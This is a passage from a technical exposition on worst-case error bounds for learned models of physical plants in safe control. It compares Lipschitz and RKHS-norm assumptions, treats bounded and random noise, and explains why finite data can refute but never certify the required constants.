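The measured values can tighten this bound. The difference f − s is zero at every sample, so by the reproducing property its inner product with each k(·, xᵢ) is zero. Since s is a weighted sum of these humps, f − s and s are orthogonal, and ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖². Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to f − s instead of f gives

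|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²), with ‖s‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove this version in a different way and note that it is less widely known. They also show that an extra sample never widens the resulting interval for f(x). The bound is the smallest that follows from B and the data, because adding a suitable multiple of k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ) to s gives a function that passes through every sample, has norm exactly B and reaches the bound at x.

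For example, take the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and the 21 samples spaced 0.1 apart on [−1, 1], and suppose every measured value is 1. Then ‖s‖² is about 2.00. With B = 1.5, the simple bound midway between two samples is 1.5 × 0.2235 ≈ 0.34, while the sharper one is 0.50 × 0.2235 ≈ 0.11. Assuming B = 1.4 would make B² − ‖s‖² negative, which would prove the assumption false. A nonnegative difference would not prove the assumption true, because the interpolant's norm is only a lower limit on the norm of f, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*.

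These formulas bound the error of s, but the learned model g may be a neural network. If B limits the norm of the plant, the triangle inequality gives

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |s(x) − g(x)| + P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²),

where the first term is the computable distance between two known functions. If B limits the norm of f − g instead, the engineer interpolates the residuals f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ), and the bound becomes |s(x)| + P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²) with s and its norm taken from the residuals. For smooth kernels this second option excludes ReLU networks. With one input, the Matérn-3/2 kernel requires a second derivative whose square has a finite integral, and a function with kinks has none. So if f is in the RKHS and g has kinks, f − g is not in the RKHS and no B is valid for it.

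### The hidden bump again

In the bump example, the model error is zero at all 21 samples and rises to 1 midway between 0.3 and 0.4. With the exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, only the two neighbouring samples affect the power function at a point between them. At the midpoint, each neighbour is 0.05 away, and the formula for P reduces to

P² = (1 − e^(−0.1)) / (1 + e^(−0.1)) = tanh(0.05), so P ≈ 0.2235.

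We can compute the bump's norm from the integral formula. The bump has a slope of magnitude 20 over a length of 0.1, so the integral of f′² is 400 × 0.1 = 40. The integral of f² is about 0.033, and f is zero at −1 and 1. The formula then gives a squared norm of about 20.02 and a norm of about 4.47. The bound at the midpoint is 4.47 × 0.2235 ≈ 1.00, which is the height of the bump. As with the Lipschitz bound in this example, an engineer who knew the exact constant would get the exact worst error.

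The Lipschitz and RKHS assumptions give different error bounds when there is more than one bump. A Lipschitz constant of 20 allows a bump of height 1 in each of the 20 gaps between samples, and the Lipschitz bound is still 1. In the RKHS, the squared norms of bumps in separate gaps add up, so 20 bumps have a norm of about 20. Allowing for all of them requires B = 20, which raises the bound at each midpoint to 4.47, although the true error is still 1. The data cannot reduce this bound because every residual is zero. A norm bound is therefore loose for a plant that is equally rough everywhere, though it is tight for one that is rough in a single place.

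These numbers depend strongly on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, the two neighbouring samples alone reduce P at the midpoint to about 0.0035, and the other 19 can only lower it further. Any function in this RKHS that vanishes at the samples and has height 1 at the midpoint therefore has a norm of at least 1/0.0035, or about 280. The triangular bump has kinks, so it is not in this RKHS.

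Kanagawa and colleagues give the general rates. For a Matérn kernel and a small enough fill distance h, P is at most a constant times h^α, and for the squared-exponential kernel it shrinks exponentially in 1/h. On a grid in six dimensions, halving a Matérn bound multiplies the number of samples by about 2^(6/α), which is 4,096 for the exponential kernel (α = 1/2), 64 for α = 1 and 4 for α = 3. Halving the Lipschitz bound also takes 64 times as many samples, but it requires only a limit on the slope, while the RKHS for α = 1 with six inputs requires derivatives up to order 4. No other method has a better worst-case rate over the same RKHS, because a bound on the RKHS norm limits an integral and so still permits tall, narrow features.

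### Noise with a known limit

Suppose each measurement differs from f(xᵢ) by at most η. The interpolant of the noisy data, s̃, differs from the interpolant of the exact values by the weighted sum of the noise, which is at most η Σ|wᵢ|. Maddalena and colleagues add this term to the noise-free bound:

|f(x) − s̃(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² + Δ − ‖s̃‖²) + η Σ|wᵢ(x)|.

The noise may have made the interpolant's squared norm larger than it would be with exact values. Δ is the largest possible increase, and a standard optimisation routine can compute it. If the engineer uses a smoothed prediction instead of the interpolant, the bound has a third term, the distance between the two predictions at x.

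This bound is easy to evaluate but not the smallest possible, because each term assumes its own worst-case noise. The smallest upper limit on f(x) is the largest value at x of any function with norm at most B that passes within η of every measurement. It corresponds to the upper envelope in the Lipschitz case. Scharnhorst and co-authors (2023) compute it by solving a convex optimisation problem at each x, with a number of variables proportional to the number of samples.

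Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, obtain a simpler formula by limiting the noise as a whole. They assume that the sum of the squared noise values is at most Γ². For every λ > 0, they prove that

|f(x) − m_λ(x)| ≤ β_λ σ_λ(x), with β_λ² = B² + Γ²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

This method applies the noise-free bound to the plant and the noise together, whose combined squared norm is at most B² + Γ²/λ. The free parameter λ need not be a variance. Every value gives a valid interval, and choosing the best λ separately for the upper and the lower limit at each x gives the tightest limits that B and Γ allow. For example, suppose B = 1, Γ = 0.1, and the only measurement is 0, at a point where k(x, x) = 1. The bound at that point is 0.14 for λ = 0.01 and falls to 0.1, the size of the noise, as λ approaches zero.

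If each of n measurements has noise of at most η, then Γ² = nη² is a valid choice, but the resulting bound is looser than Scharnhorst and co-authors' when n > 1. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) removes this loss by using a separate parameter for each noise limit. It also covers noise limits that link several measurements, and plants with several outputs. In its example, a quadrotor measures its own acceleration in wind that is stronger horizontally than vertically, so the noise limit on each of the quadrotor's axes depends on the quadrotor's tilt. Again, any positive parameters give a valid bound, so an engineer can stop the optimisation early.

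None of these deterministic bounds can rely on noise averaging out. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, the deterministic bound was much tighter than a 99% probabilistic bound with few samples, but the deterministic bound stopped tightening with more samples, and the probabilistic bound eventually became tighter.

### Random noise and the factor β

Probabilistic bounds usually assume that the noise has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with a constant R, which roughly means that large values are no more likely than for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation R. Noise with mean zero that never exceeds R qualifies. The usual form of the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

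|f(x) − m_λ(x)| ≤ β σ_λ(x) for every x in the domain.

Srinivas and co-authors (2010) proved the first such bound for Gaussian-process regression. Their β depends on the maximum information gain, which measures how much any set of n measurements could reveal about the function. This quantity can be hard to compute, and the available limits on it grow with n. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) reduced β but kept the information gain. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a determinant that the engineer can compute from the actual sample positions. For λ = 1, their formula is

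β = B + R √(log det(K + I) + 2 log(1/δ)).

Any other λ reduces to this case if the engineer divides the kernel by λ, which leaves the prediction unchanged, multiplies every norm by √λ and divides the standard deviation by √λ. The result is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)),

which is also the form of an earlier bound by Abbasi-Yadkori (2013).

Fiedler and colleagues state their theorem for all λ > 0 without this rescaling, and for λ < 1 their β can be too small. Suppose the plant is zero everywhere, B = 1 and k(x, x) = 1, and there is one measurement with Gaussian noise of standard deviation R = 0.1. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, σ_λ at the measured point is about 0.0995. The theorem gives β ≈ 1.26, so the error bound there is 0.125. The actual prediction error is the noise divided by 1.01, which exceeds 0.125 in magnitude in about 21% of repetitions, although δ allows at most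 5%. The rescaled formula gives β ≈ 4.26 and a bound of 0.42.

B enters β as a separate term, so it contributes B σ_λ(x) to the error bound. In the example, B accounts for 1 of β's 4.26. The remaining 3.26 comes from the noise, but the formula multiplies it by the same standard deviation. This makes the bound looser than necessary far from the samples, where σ_λ is large but the noise hardly affects the prediction because the measurements have almost no weight there.

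Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, keep the two sources of error apart. Their bound is

B √(σ_λ(x)² − λ‖w(x)‖²) + a noise term,

where w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹κ(x) contains the weights of the measurements in the prediction. For sub-Gaussian noise, the noise term is roughly R‖w(x)‖ times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. To make it hold at all x at once, they bound it on a fine grid and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the points in between.

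Teutsch and colleagues use the same approach to derive noise terms for bounded noise, for noise with heavier, exponential tails and for noise of which only the variance is known, and they extend it to correlated noise. The variance-only version is of limited use because its factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points. In simulations with bounded noise, one to three inputs and up to 1,000 samples, the new bounds were tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. Fiedler and colleagues' bound for independent noise also separates the two terms. It was up to 7.5% tighter than the new bounds when samples were few, but its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of samples.

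Teutsch and colleagues also test the bounds in a control task, where the unknown part of the plant is exp(−x²) sin(10x) and the controller must keep the next state above a limit. With their bound, the controller found a provably safe input from more starting states than with the older ones. However, their assumed norm bound, B = 1 with the kernel exp(−r²/0.005), is too small. At x = ±0.157 the function is about ±0.976, and the kernel between these two points is almost zero, so any function with these two values has an RKHS norm of at least about √(2 × 0.976²) ≈ 1.38. The comparison is still informative, but the safety guarantee does not apply to this plant.

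### A fixed plant or a random one

In all the bounds so far, the plant is one fixed function and any probability refers to the noise. The Bayesian interpretation instead assumes that the plant is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which makes B unnecessary. With exact measurements, f(x) lies within 1.96 P(x) of the prediction in 95% of the draws that match the data.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) extend this kind of statement to a whole domain. According to *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022), the method bounds the error on a finite grid and then uses Lipschitz properties of the process to cover the points between. Because the error at each grid point is Gaussian, it exceeds β standard deviations with probability at most exp(−β²/2). Setting β = √(2 log(M/δ)) therefore keeps the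 total failure probability over M grid points to at most δ. For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.45.

With the exponential kernel, the bump's height is 4.47 standard deviations. Under the Bayesian reading, an error that large at that midpoint would occur in about one draw in 130,000, so a 95% interval there excludes it. But if the plant is fixed and B = 4.47, the bump is an allowed plant and the bound has to cover it. The Bayesian probability describes a population of plants, so an engineer with a single machine has to justify treating it as a typical draw. Wenzel and colleagues consider a fixed, unknown function the more suitable assumption for many control problems. Capone and colleagues choose the Bayesian assumption because it lets them infer a range of plausible lengthscales from data, and they see no obvious equivalent for a fixed plant.

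For the three kernels above, no norm bound B holds for even 95% of draws from the Gaussian-process prior, because almost every draw lies outside the RKHS. Suppose f is a draw and the engineer measures it exactly at n points. The measurements y have covariance K, so the squared norm of the interpolant, yᵀK⁻¹y, is a sum of n squared independent standard Gaussian variables. Its expected value is n, and with probability one it grows without limit as samples accumulate. This could not happen if f were in the RKHS, because the interpolant's norm would never exceed ‖f‖.

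Draws from a Gaussian process are rougher than the functions in its kernel's RKHS. For a Matérn kernel on d-dimensional inputs, Kanagawa and colleagues find a difference of d/2 orders of smoothness. For the exponential kernel in one dimension, functions in the RKHS have a square-integrable derivative, while typical draws are continuous but nowhere differentiable. A draw can belong to the larger RKHS of a rougher kernel, but an error bound based on its norm there must also use that kernel's power function, which is larger.

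### RKHS norms and Lipschitz constants

A norm bound always limits how quickly a function can change. Applying the reproducing property at two points and then Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the squared-exponential kernel, the values of f at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most √2 Br/ℓ, so f has Lipschitz constant √2 B/ℓ. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, the constant is √3 B/ℓ. For the exponential kernel, the difference is at most B√(2r/ℓ), which is a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2 and gives no Lipschitz constant. The function |x|^(3/4) belongs to this kernel's RKHS on [−1, 1], although its slope is unbounded near zero.

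An engineer who has a valid norm bound B for a smooth kernel should use it to bound the error directly, without first converting it into a Lipschitz constant. For a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and a function that is zero at samples spaced 0.1 apart, the Lipschitz formula gives an error bound of √2 B × 0.05 ≈ 0.07B at the midpoint. The power function gives at most 0.0035B, which is 20 times smaller.

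The opposite conversion, from a Lipschitz constant to an RKHS norm bound, works for the exponential kernel in one dimension. If f has Lipschitz constant L and |f| ≤ M on [−1, 1], the integral formula with ℓ = 1 gives ‖f‖² ≤ L² + 2M². This conversion also loses precision. If a model error has L = 2 and vanishes at the 21 samples, the Lipschitz formula bounds it by 0.1. Using that bound as M gives a norm of at most about 2.0, and the resulting RKHS bound midway between adjacent samples is 0.45.

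For smoother kernels, a Lipschitz constant implies no norm bound. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its kink excludes it from the Matérn-3/2 space. Smooth functions with the same Lipschitz constant can have arbitrarily large norms. The functions sin(ωx)/ω are infinitely differentiable and all have Lipschitz constant 1, but their second derivatives reach ω in magnitude, so their Matérn-3/2 norms grow without limit as ω increases. With more inputs, even the exponential kernel has this problem. For d = 3, its RKHS requires derivatives up to order α + d/2 = 2, which a function with a kink along a surface does not have. A known limit on a plant's slope, such as the stiffness of a contact spring, is therefore not enough to justify a value of B for these kernels.

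## Checking that the plant belongs to the assumed class

An error bound needs a valid constant, which some plants don't have. If the plant's output jumps, no finite L is a valid Lipschitz constant. If the plant lies outside the chosen RKHS, no finite B bounds its norm. An engineer can often tell from the physics that no valid constant exists, before collecting any data.

### Jumps

Dry friction is a common cause of jumps. In the simplest model, friction slows a sliding body at a constant rate c at any speed. The acceleration is −c when the body moves to the right and +c when it moves to the left. The velocities v and −v are 2v apart, but their accelerations differ by 2c. The difference in acceleration divided by the difference in velocity is c/v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero, so f has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around v = 0. A continuous learned model has a worst-case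 error of at least c, because it predicts nearly equal accelerations just to either side of v = 0, where the true accelerations differ by 2c.

The same body can satisfy the Lipschitz assumption in discrete time. Suppose friction is the only force and f maps the velocity v to the velocity one time step τ later. Then f(v) is v − cτ for v > cτ, v + cτ for v < −cτ, and zero in between, because the body comes to rest within the step. This function has Lipschitz constant 1.

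Even in discrete time, impacts can make the next velocity jump as the starting position changes. Suppose a ball falls at 2 m/s and rebounds at 1 m/s, and the time step is 0.01 s. If we ignore gravity during the step, the next velocity is −2 m/s when the ball starts more than 2 cm above the floor and +1 m/s when it starts any lower. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) avoids learning this jump directly. Its networks represent the distance between two bodies and the geometry of their contact, which vary smoothly, and the method derives the impacts from these. With 60 seconds of real-world data, it predicted realistic impacts and sticking. A bound on the error in the distance would still not bound the error in the next velocity, since a tiny change in distance can determine whether an impact happens within the step.

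A switching controller causes a jump only if the engineer learns the plant and controller as one function. For example, the rate at which a heated room warms can be a linear function of its temperature and the heater setting. Once a thermostat controls the setting, the rate as a function of temperature alone jumps at the switching temperature. Keeping the control input as an argument of f avoids the jump.

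### Kinks and steep slopes

A motor saturates when it reaches its maximum torque, and a valve has a dead zone if it does not respond to small commands. The simplest models represent each effect as a continuous function made of straight pieces, whose Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. These functions have kinks, like the force of a contact spring, so the Lipschitz bound applies to them but the curvature bound does not.

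Stiff contact has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it may be too large to use. If a 1 kg body presses against a surface with a stiffness of 10⁶ N/m, its acceleration changes by 10⁶ m/s² per metre of compression. Even if the model fits every sample exactly, a bound based on this constant can guarantee an acceleration error of at most 1 m/s² only within a micrometre of a sample. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) varied the stiffness of a simulated contact and found that stiffness alone severely degraded training, generalisation and data efficiency. They also question test simulators that do not reflect the stiffness of rigid robots. A Lipschitz constant computed from a simulator that is too soft would be too small for the real machine.

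### What the Matérn and Gaussian spaces contain

The RKHS of a Matérn kernel is a Sobolev space, which contains the functions with a given order of smoothness, here the α + d/2 from Kanagawa and colleagues. The order need not be a whole number, and derivatives are defined in an averaged sense that ignores isolated kinks. *Sobolev Algorithm for Local Smoothness Analysis (SALSA)* (Avesani, Ling and colleagues, 2025) states that a function of one variable with a jump has every order up to but not including 1/2, and one with a kink has every order up to but not including 3/2. With more inputs, the same limits apply to a jump or kink along a surface.

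No Matérn RKHS contains a function with a jump, because α + d/2 is always above 1/2. It can contain a function with a kink only if α + d/2 is below 3/2. With one input, the exponential kernel (α = 1/2) meets this condition and the Matérn-3/2 kernel does not. With two inputs, the exponential kernel fails because α + d/2 equals 3/2. With three or more inputs, every Matérn kernel fails.

Wenzel and colleagues list the norms of several functions on [−1, 1] for three Matérn kernels. The function |x| has norm 1.5275 for the exponential kernel, the roughest of the three, and an infinite norm for the two smoother ones. The integral formula for the exponential kernel gives the same value, since the squared norm is 1 + ½(2 + 2/3) = 7/3. The function x², which has no kink, has finite norms of 1.59, 3.23 and 3.59 for the three kernels.

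The squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, has a much smaller space. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, prove that if a function in this space is constant on any open set, it is zero everywhere. The space therefore excludes saturation and dead zones. It also excludes non-zero constants, such as the acceleration of a body in free fall. Steinwart and colleagues give an orthonormal basis for the space, in which the constant function 1 would have the squared norm

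1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …

These terms shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, whatever the length scale. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem* (Dette and Zhigljavsky, 2021) credits Minh (2010) with extending the result to all polynomials, and extends it to other very smooth kernels. The Gaussian space therefore excludes x² and the force of an ideal linear spring. This is because every function in the space has a unique smooth continuation from a small region to all inputs, which must decay to zero far away. A non-zero polynomial is its own continuation and does not decay.

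| Feature of the plant on a bounded domain | Lipschitz constant | Limit on second derivatives | Matérn kernels with a finite norm | Norm for the Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | none | none | none | infinite |
| Kink | finite | none | α < 1 for one input, α < 1/2 for two, none for three or more | infinite |
| Non-zero constant or polynomial | finite | finite | all | infinite |

Papers on safe control often assume that the plant belongs to the chosen class without checking it. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each component of the dynamics belongs to the RKHS and has a known norm bound. The paper notes that this depends on choosing the right kernel, and that when little is known about the system, people often use Matérn or squared-exponential kernels because these can approximate any continuous function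 arbitrarily well. But a function that can be approximated this well may still lie outside the RKHS. For example, functions in the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS can come arbitrarily close to the constant 1 on an interval, but their norms grow without limit as they do so.

Adding kernels can solve some of these problems. The RKHS of a sum of two kernels contains every sum of a function from one space and a function from the other. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) recommends a linear plus a Gaussian kernel for functions with a linear and a smooth nonlinear part. Subtracting an estimated linear model from the data is not an adequate substitute, because a slope error of just 0.001 leaves the term 0.001x in the residual, and the norm of that term for the Gaussian kernel is infinite. A sum can also cover a plant with many inputs and a motor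 that saturates, provided the saturation enters as a separate term that depends only on the motor command. The engineer then adds an exponential kernel in the command to a smoother kernel in all the inputs.

### Restricting and splitting the domain

Some plants have a Lipschitz constant only on a restricted domain. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so it has a Lipschitz constant only if speed is bounded. The outflow from a tank is proportional to the square root of the water level, which has infinite slope at zero, so the domain must exclude levels near zero, for example by starting at 1 cm. Restricting the domain does not help with the Gaussian kernel. Steinwart and colleagues show that every function in the kernel's space on a small region extends to the whole input space with the same norm, so polynomials remain excluded on any region with an interior.

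If the plant jumps at a known place, the engineer can split the domain there and derive a separate bound for each part. The learned model must also be able to jump there, and each bound may use only samples from its own part. For dry friction, the two parts are the positive and negative velocities. If samples are 0.1 apart on [−1, 1], a velocity just above zero is then almost 0.1 from the nearest usable sample instead of at most 0.05, so the fill distance doubles, but a Lipschitz constant now exists on each side. If the engineer knows the position of the jump only approximately, either formula might apply in a strip around it, and no error bound there can be smaller than half the jump.

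Splitting also works for kinks. A saturating motor's response has two constant parts and one linear part, and each has a finite norm for every Matérn kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, each part still has an infinite norm unless it is zero.

### A wrong length scale

A plant can also fall outside the RKHS because the length scale is too long. For the squared-exponential kernel exp(−r²/ℓ²), Steinwart and colleagues prove that a shorter length scale gives a strictly larger space. A function with norm B for length scale ℓ has a norm of at most B(ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2) for a shorter scale ℓ′, and no smaller factor works for all functions. Increasing the length scale can make the norm infinite. For example, the function exp(−r²/ℓ²) has a finite norm only for length scales below √2 ℓ, so overestimating the length scale by 50% can exclude the plant.

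Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the measurements most probable under the Gaussian process. In their 2022 paper on unknown hyperparameters, Capone and colleagues warn that short and long scales may fit a small data set equally well, so this method can choose a scale that is too long, which makes the error bound too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of too long a scale by using 0.5 in the regression for 50 random functions with length scale 0.2. For 12 of them, the bounds failed in more than 0.1% of repetitions, the maximum they should allow. They found no such failures when they generated the functions as weighted sums of humps instead, so simulations can easily fail to reveal the problem.

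If the assumed length scale ℓ′ is too short, B must in general grow by the factor above for the bound to remain valid. Fiedler and colleagues also state that their bound remains valid with the same B in this case, but the following example shows otherwise. Suppose a plant has six inputs and is sampled without error at the 64 corners of a cube with sides of 1.04ℓ′. The plant is a hump of height 1, so wide that it is almost constant across the cube, and its norm is 1 for its own length scale. The interpolant computed with ℓ′ is about 2.19 at the centre of the cube, so the error is about 1.19, but the bound with B = 1 is only 0.75.

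One remedy is to cover a range of length scales. Capone and colleagues use the posterior standard deviation for the shortest scale in the range and multiply it by a factor that covers all the others. Finding the range from data requires their Bayesian assumption, including a prior distribution over length scales. For a fixed plant, the engineer needs another reason to believe that the norm is at most B for some length scale between ℓ′ and ℓ″. It is then safe to use ℓ′ and multiply B by (ℓ″/ℓ′)^(d/2). For a range from 0.2 to 0.5, this factor is about 1.6 with one input (d = 1) and 244 with twelve.

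Fiedler and colleagues instead widen the bound according to the largest difference between the assumed kernel and the true one. The engineer must know an upper limit on this difference and a norm bound for the true kernel. For squared-exponential kernels with length scales 0.2 and 0.5, the difference reaches 0.59. With 50 samples, the method adds 50 × 0.59 ≈ 30 to the assumed noise variance, although the actual variance in their experiment was 0.25. The widened bounds contained every test function in every repetition, but their average width was about 95. A band that wide is useless for the function in the paper's illustration, which has norm 2 and so never exceeds 2 in magnitude.

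A rougher kernel admits more plants but has a larger power function. Suppose the plant is x² on [−1, 1], with exact samples 0.1 apart. For the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, the simple bound B P(x) midway between samples is 1.59 × 0.2235 ≈ 0.36. For the next smoother kernel in Wenzel and colleagues' list, (1 + r) exp(−r), the bound is at most 3.23 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.03. An engineer who cannot rule out a kink has to use the exponential kernel and accept a bound twelve times as wide.

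### When interpolant norms keep growing

In principle, exact data can reveal that a plant's norm is infinite. A plant belongs to the RKHS if and only if the norms of its interpolants stay below some fixed number for all possible sets of samples. One example of a function outside the RKHS jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, midway between two samples. For the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, the norm of its interpolant grows from about 4.7 at a sample spacing of 0.1 to 14 at 0.01 and 45 at 0.001.

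Avesani and colleagues use this growth to locate jumps and kinks. If the plant has smoothness β and the kernel's space has a higher order τ, the interpolant's norm grows at most like h^(β−τ) as the fill distance h shrinks. Their one-dimensional tests use τ = 3, so halving h multiplies the norm by about 5.7 near a jump and 2.8 near a kink. The method correctly identified both but needed many exact samples. The tests with a fixed set of points used 20,000 points in one dimension and up to 300,000 in three.

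Wenzel and colleagues write that unbounded growth is easy to detect, but no finite set of samples can prove that growth will continue. A continuous function that rises from −1 to 1 between −0.0005 and 0.0005 has the same values as the jump at all the samples above. Its norm is about 45, so its interpolant norms stop growing at finer spacings. Conversely, a plant whose interpolant norms seem to have levelled off may have a jump or kink between two samples. With noisy measurements, the interpolant norms keep growing even for a smooth plant, because the interpolant has to pass through the noisy values.

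The lower bound on a function's norm can also grow too slowly to notice. For example, the constant function 1 has infinite norm under the Gaussian kernel, but its value and first 20 derivatives at a single point show only that the norm is at least 1.9. Knowing the first 200 derivatives raises this bound to 3.4.

A similar problem may affect one of Wenzel and colleagues' examples, a control law for a chemical reactor with two state variables. They choose the exponential kernel because the law does not look very smooth, and they estimate the law's norm as 46. Their error bound held at all 10,000 points of a test grid. But control laws with limited control inputs often have kinks where a limit takes effect, and for a function of two variables, a kink along a curve narrowly fails this kernel's smoothness condition. If the law has such a kink, its norm is infinite, and the interpolant norms grow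 more slowly than any power of 1/h.

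## What data can and cannot say about the constant

Even if the physics shows that the plant has a finite constant, the engineer still needs a number at least as large as that constant to compute an error bound. A finite set of samples cannot supply one, because it gives only a lower limit on the constant.

### The largest slope and the interpolant's norm

Let e be one component of f − g, and suppose the measurements are exact. (The argument is the same for f alone.) Compute the slope between every pair of samples and take the largest:

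L̂ = the largest of |e(zᵢ) − e(zⱼ)| / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs of samples.

A Lipschitz constant has to satisfy its defining inequality at every pair of points, including the sampled pairs, so every valid L is at least L̂. For an RKHS, every valid B is at least ‖s‖, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant s, because ‖e‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖e − s‖².

Raising either limit would require more information. The upper envelope built with the constant L̂ passes through every sample and has Lipschitz constant L̂, so e could be that envelope. Likewise, e could be s.

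Noise makes the raw slope unreliable even as a lower limit. If each measurement can be off by 0.05, a constant function can appear to have a slope of 100 between two points 0.001 apart. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for errors in both outputs and inputs. If the outputs are off by at most η and the inputs by at most ν, the true outputs differ by at least |yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2η, and the true inputs are at most ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2ν apart. The largest value of

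(|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2η) / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2ν),

or zero if all the values are negative, is therefore a lower limit on L.

### Why there is no upper limit

For any number C, some function that fits the samples has a Lipschitz constant greater than C. As before, adding a function b that is zero at every sample leaves the data unchanged. Let b be a cone with slope A, centred at a point that is not a sample and falling to zero by the nearest sample. If e has Lipschitz constant L, the slope of e + b along the side of the cone is at least A − L in magnitude. Setting A = L + C + 1 makes this slope larger than C.

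For the RKHS norm, take v = k(·, z*) − Σ wᵢ k(·, zᵢ), the function from the derivation of the power function. It is zero at every sample and orthogonal to s, and its norm is P(z*). The function s + cv fits the samples for every c, and its squared norm is ‖s‖² + c²P(z*)². As c grows from zero, the norm takes every value from ‖s‖ upwards.

Any formula that computes an upper limit from the samples gives the same output for all these functions, so it is too low for any whose constant exceeds that output. Choosing each sample point based on earlier measurements does not help. If we run a fixed procedure on e and then place the cone b between the points it chose, the procedure will choose the same points for e + b and obtain the same data.

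In the hidden-bump example, all 21 residuals are zero, so both computed values are 0, although the true values are 20 and 4.47. Multiplying the computed values by a safety factor would still give 0.

### Testing an assumption against the samples

Samples can refute an assumed constant. Milanese and Novara test whether any function satisfies the gradient bound and fits the measurements to within the noise limit. If none does, at least one of the assumptions is false. If one does, the assumptions are consistent with the data but may still be false.

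An assumed gradient bound γ and noise limit η can be tested by computing the upper envelope f⁺ from the samples and checking that f⁺(zᵢ) ≥ yᵢ − η at every sample. If the inequality fails at some zᵢ, the largest value the plant could have there is below the smallest value the measurement allows. Milanese and Novara prove that if the inequality is strict at every sample, a function satisfying both bounds exists, which they construct by smoothing the average of the upper and lower envelopes. The test is inconclusive if the inequality holds at every sample but with equality at one or more.

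Writing out f⁺ turns the test into a condition on pairs of samples:

|yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ γ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + 2η for every i and j.

For each noise limit, the smallest gradient bound that the data do not refute is the largest corrected slope defined above, with ν = 0. Milanese and Novara split the noise limit into a fixed part and a part proportional to the output, and plot the smallest unrefuted γ as a surface over the two parts. The data refute every combination of noise limit and gradient bound below the surface. Milanese and Novara call the combinations above it "validated", meaning only that they are consistent with the data.

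The smallest gradient bound γ consistent with the data falls as the noise allowance η grows. For measurements of 0 and 0.6 at points one unit apart, this γ is 0.4 when η = 0.1 and zero when η = 0.3, because a constant function then fits both measurements to within η. An engineer who overstates the noise can therefore make a very small gradient bound pass the test.

Choosing a point just above the surface is unsafe because the true gradient bound could be far higher. If the noise limit is correct, the surface is a lower limit on that bound, and more samples can raise it but never lower it. A point exactly on the surface, where γ is positive, also requires an implausible pair of measurement errors. The two sides of the inequality are equal for the pair of samples that determines γ, so one measurement must be too high by exactly η and the other too low by exactly η. The envelopes meet at those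 two samples, so the error bound leaves no uncertainty about the plant's value there.

In the bump example with exact data, the smallest constant for the model error that is consistent with the data is zero. If an engineer chose 0.1 to leave some margin, that constant would pass the test and give an error bound of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, although the true worst-case error is 1.

*Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) considers choosing the constant that gives the tightest error estimate among those consistent with a data set, though further data might invalidate that constant. When the constants are in doubt, the paper suggests varying them to find which ones strongly affect the result, so that engineers can investigate those further. The computed bounds may jump as a constant changes, so trying only a few nearby values may miss a large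 effect.

Milanese and Novara's water heater example shows how people choose the constant in practice. They fitted a neural network to the recorded temperatures and voltages, found that its largest gradient was 2.5 in scaled coordinates, and assumed a bound of 2.7 for the plant. They note that the simulation error hardly changes for nearby values. That is a good reason to trust the predictions, but it is not evidence that the plant's gradient stays below 2.7 between the samples.

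The other example is a simulated mass on a spring whose equation is known, so we can check the constant. The next position depends on the input force u through the term 0.047 tanh(3u), which the fitted linear model approximates as 0.06u. At u = 0, the difference between the two terms has slope 3 × 0.047 − 0.06 = 0.081, about 34 times the assumed gradient bound of 0.0024. The difference never exceeds 0.016 for the inputs used, while the noise allowance was 0.08, so the measurements give little information about its slope. The resulting model still predicted well even though the constant behind its error bound was badly wrong, with a root mean square simulation error of 0.091, compared with 0.262 for the better of two neural networks.

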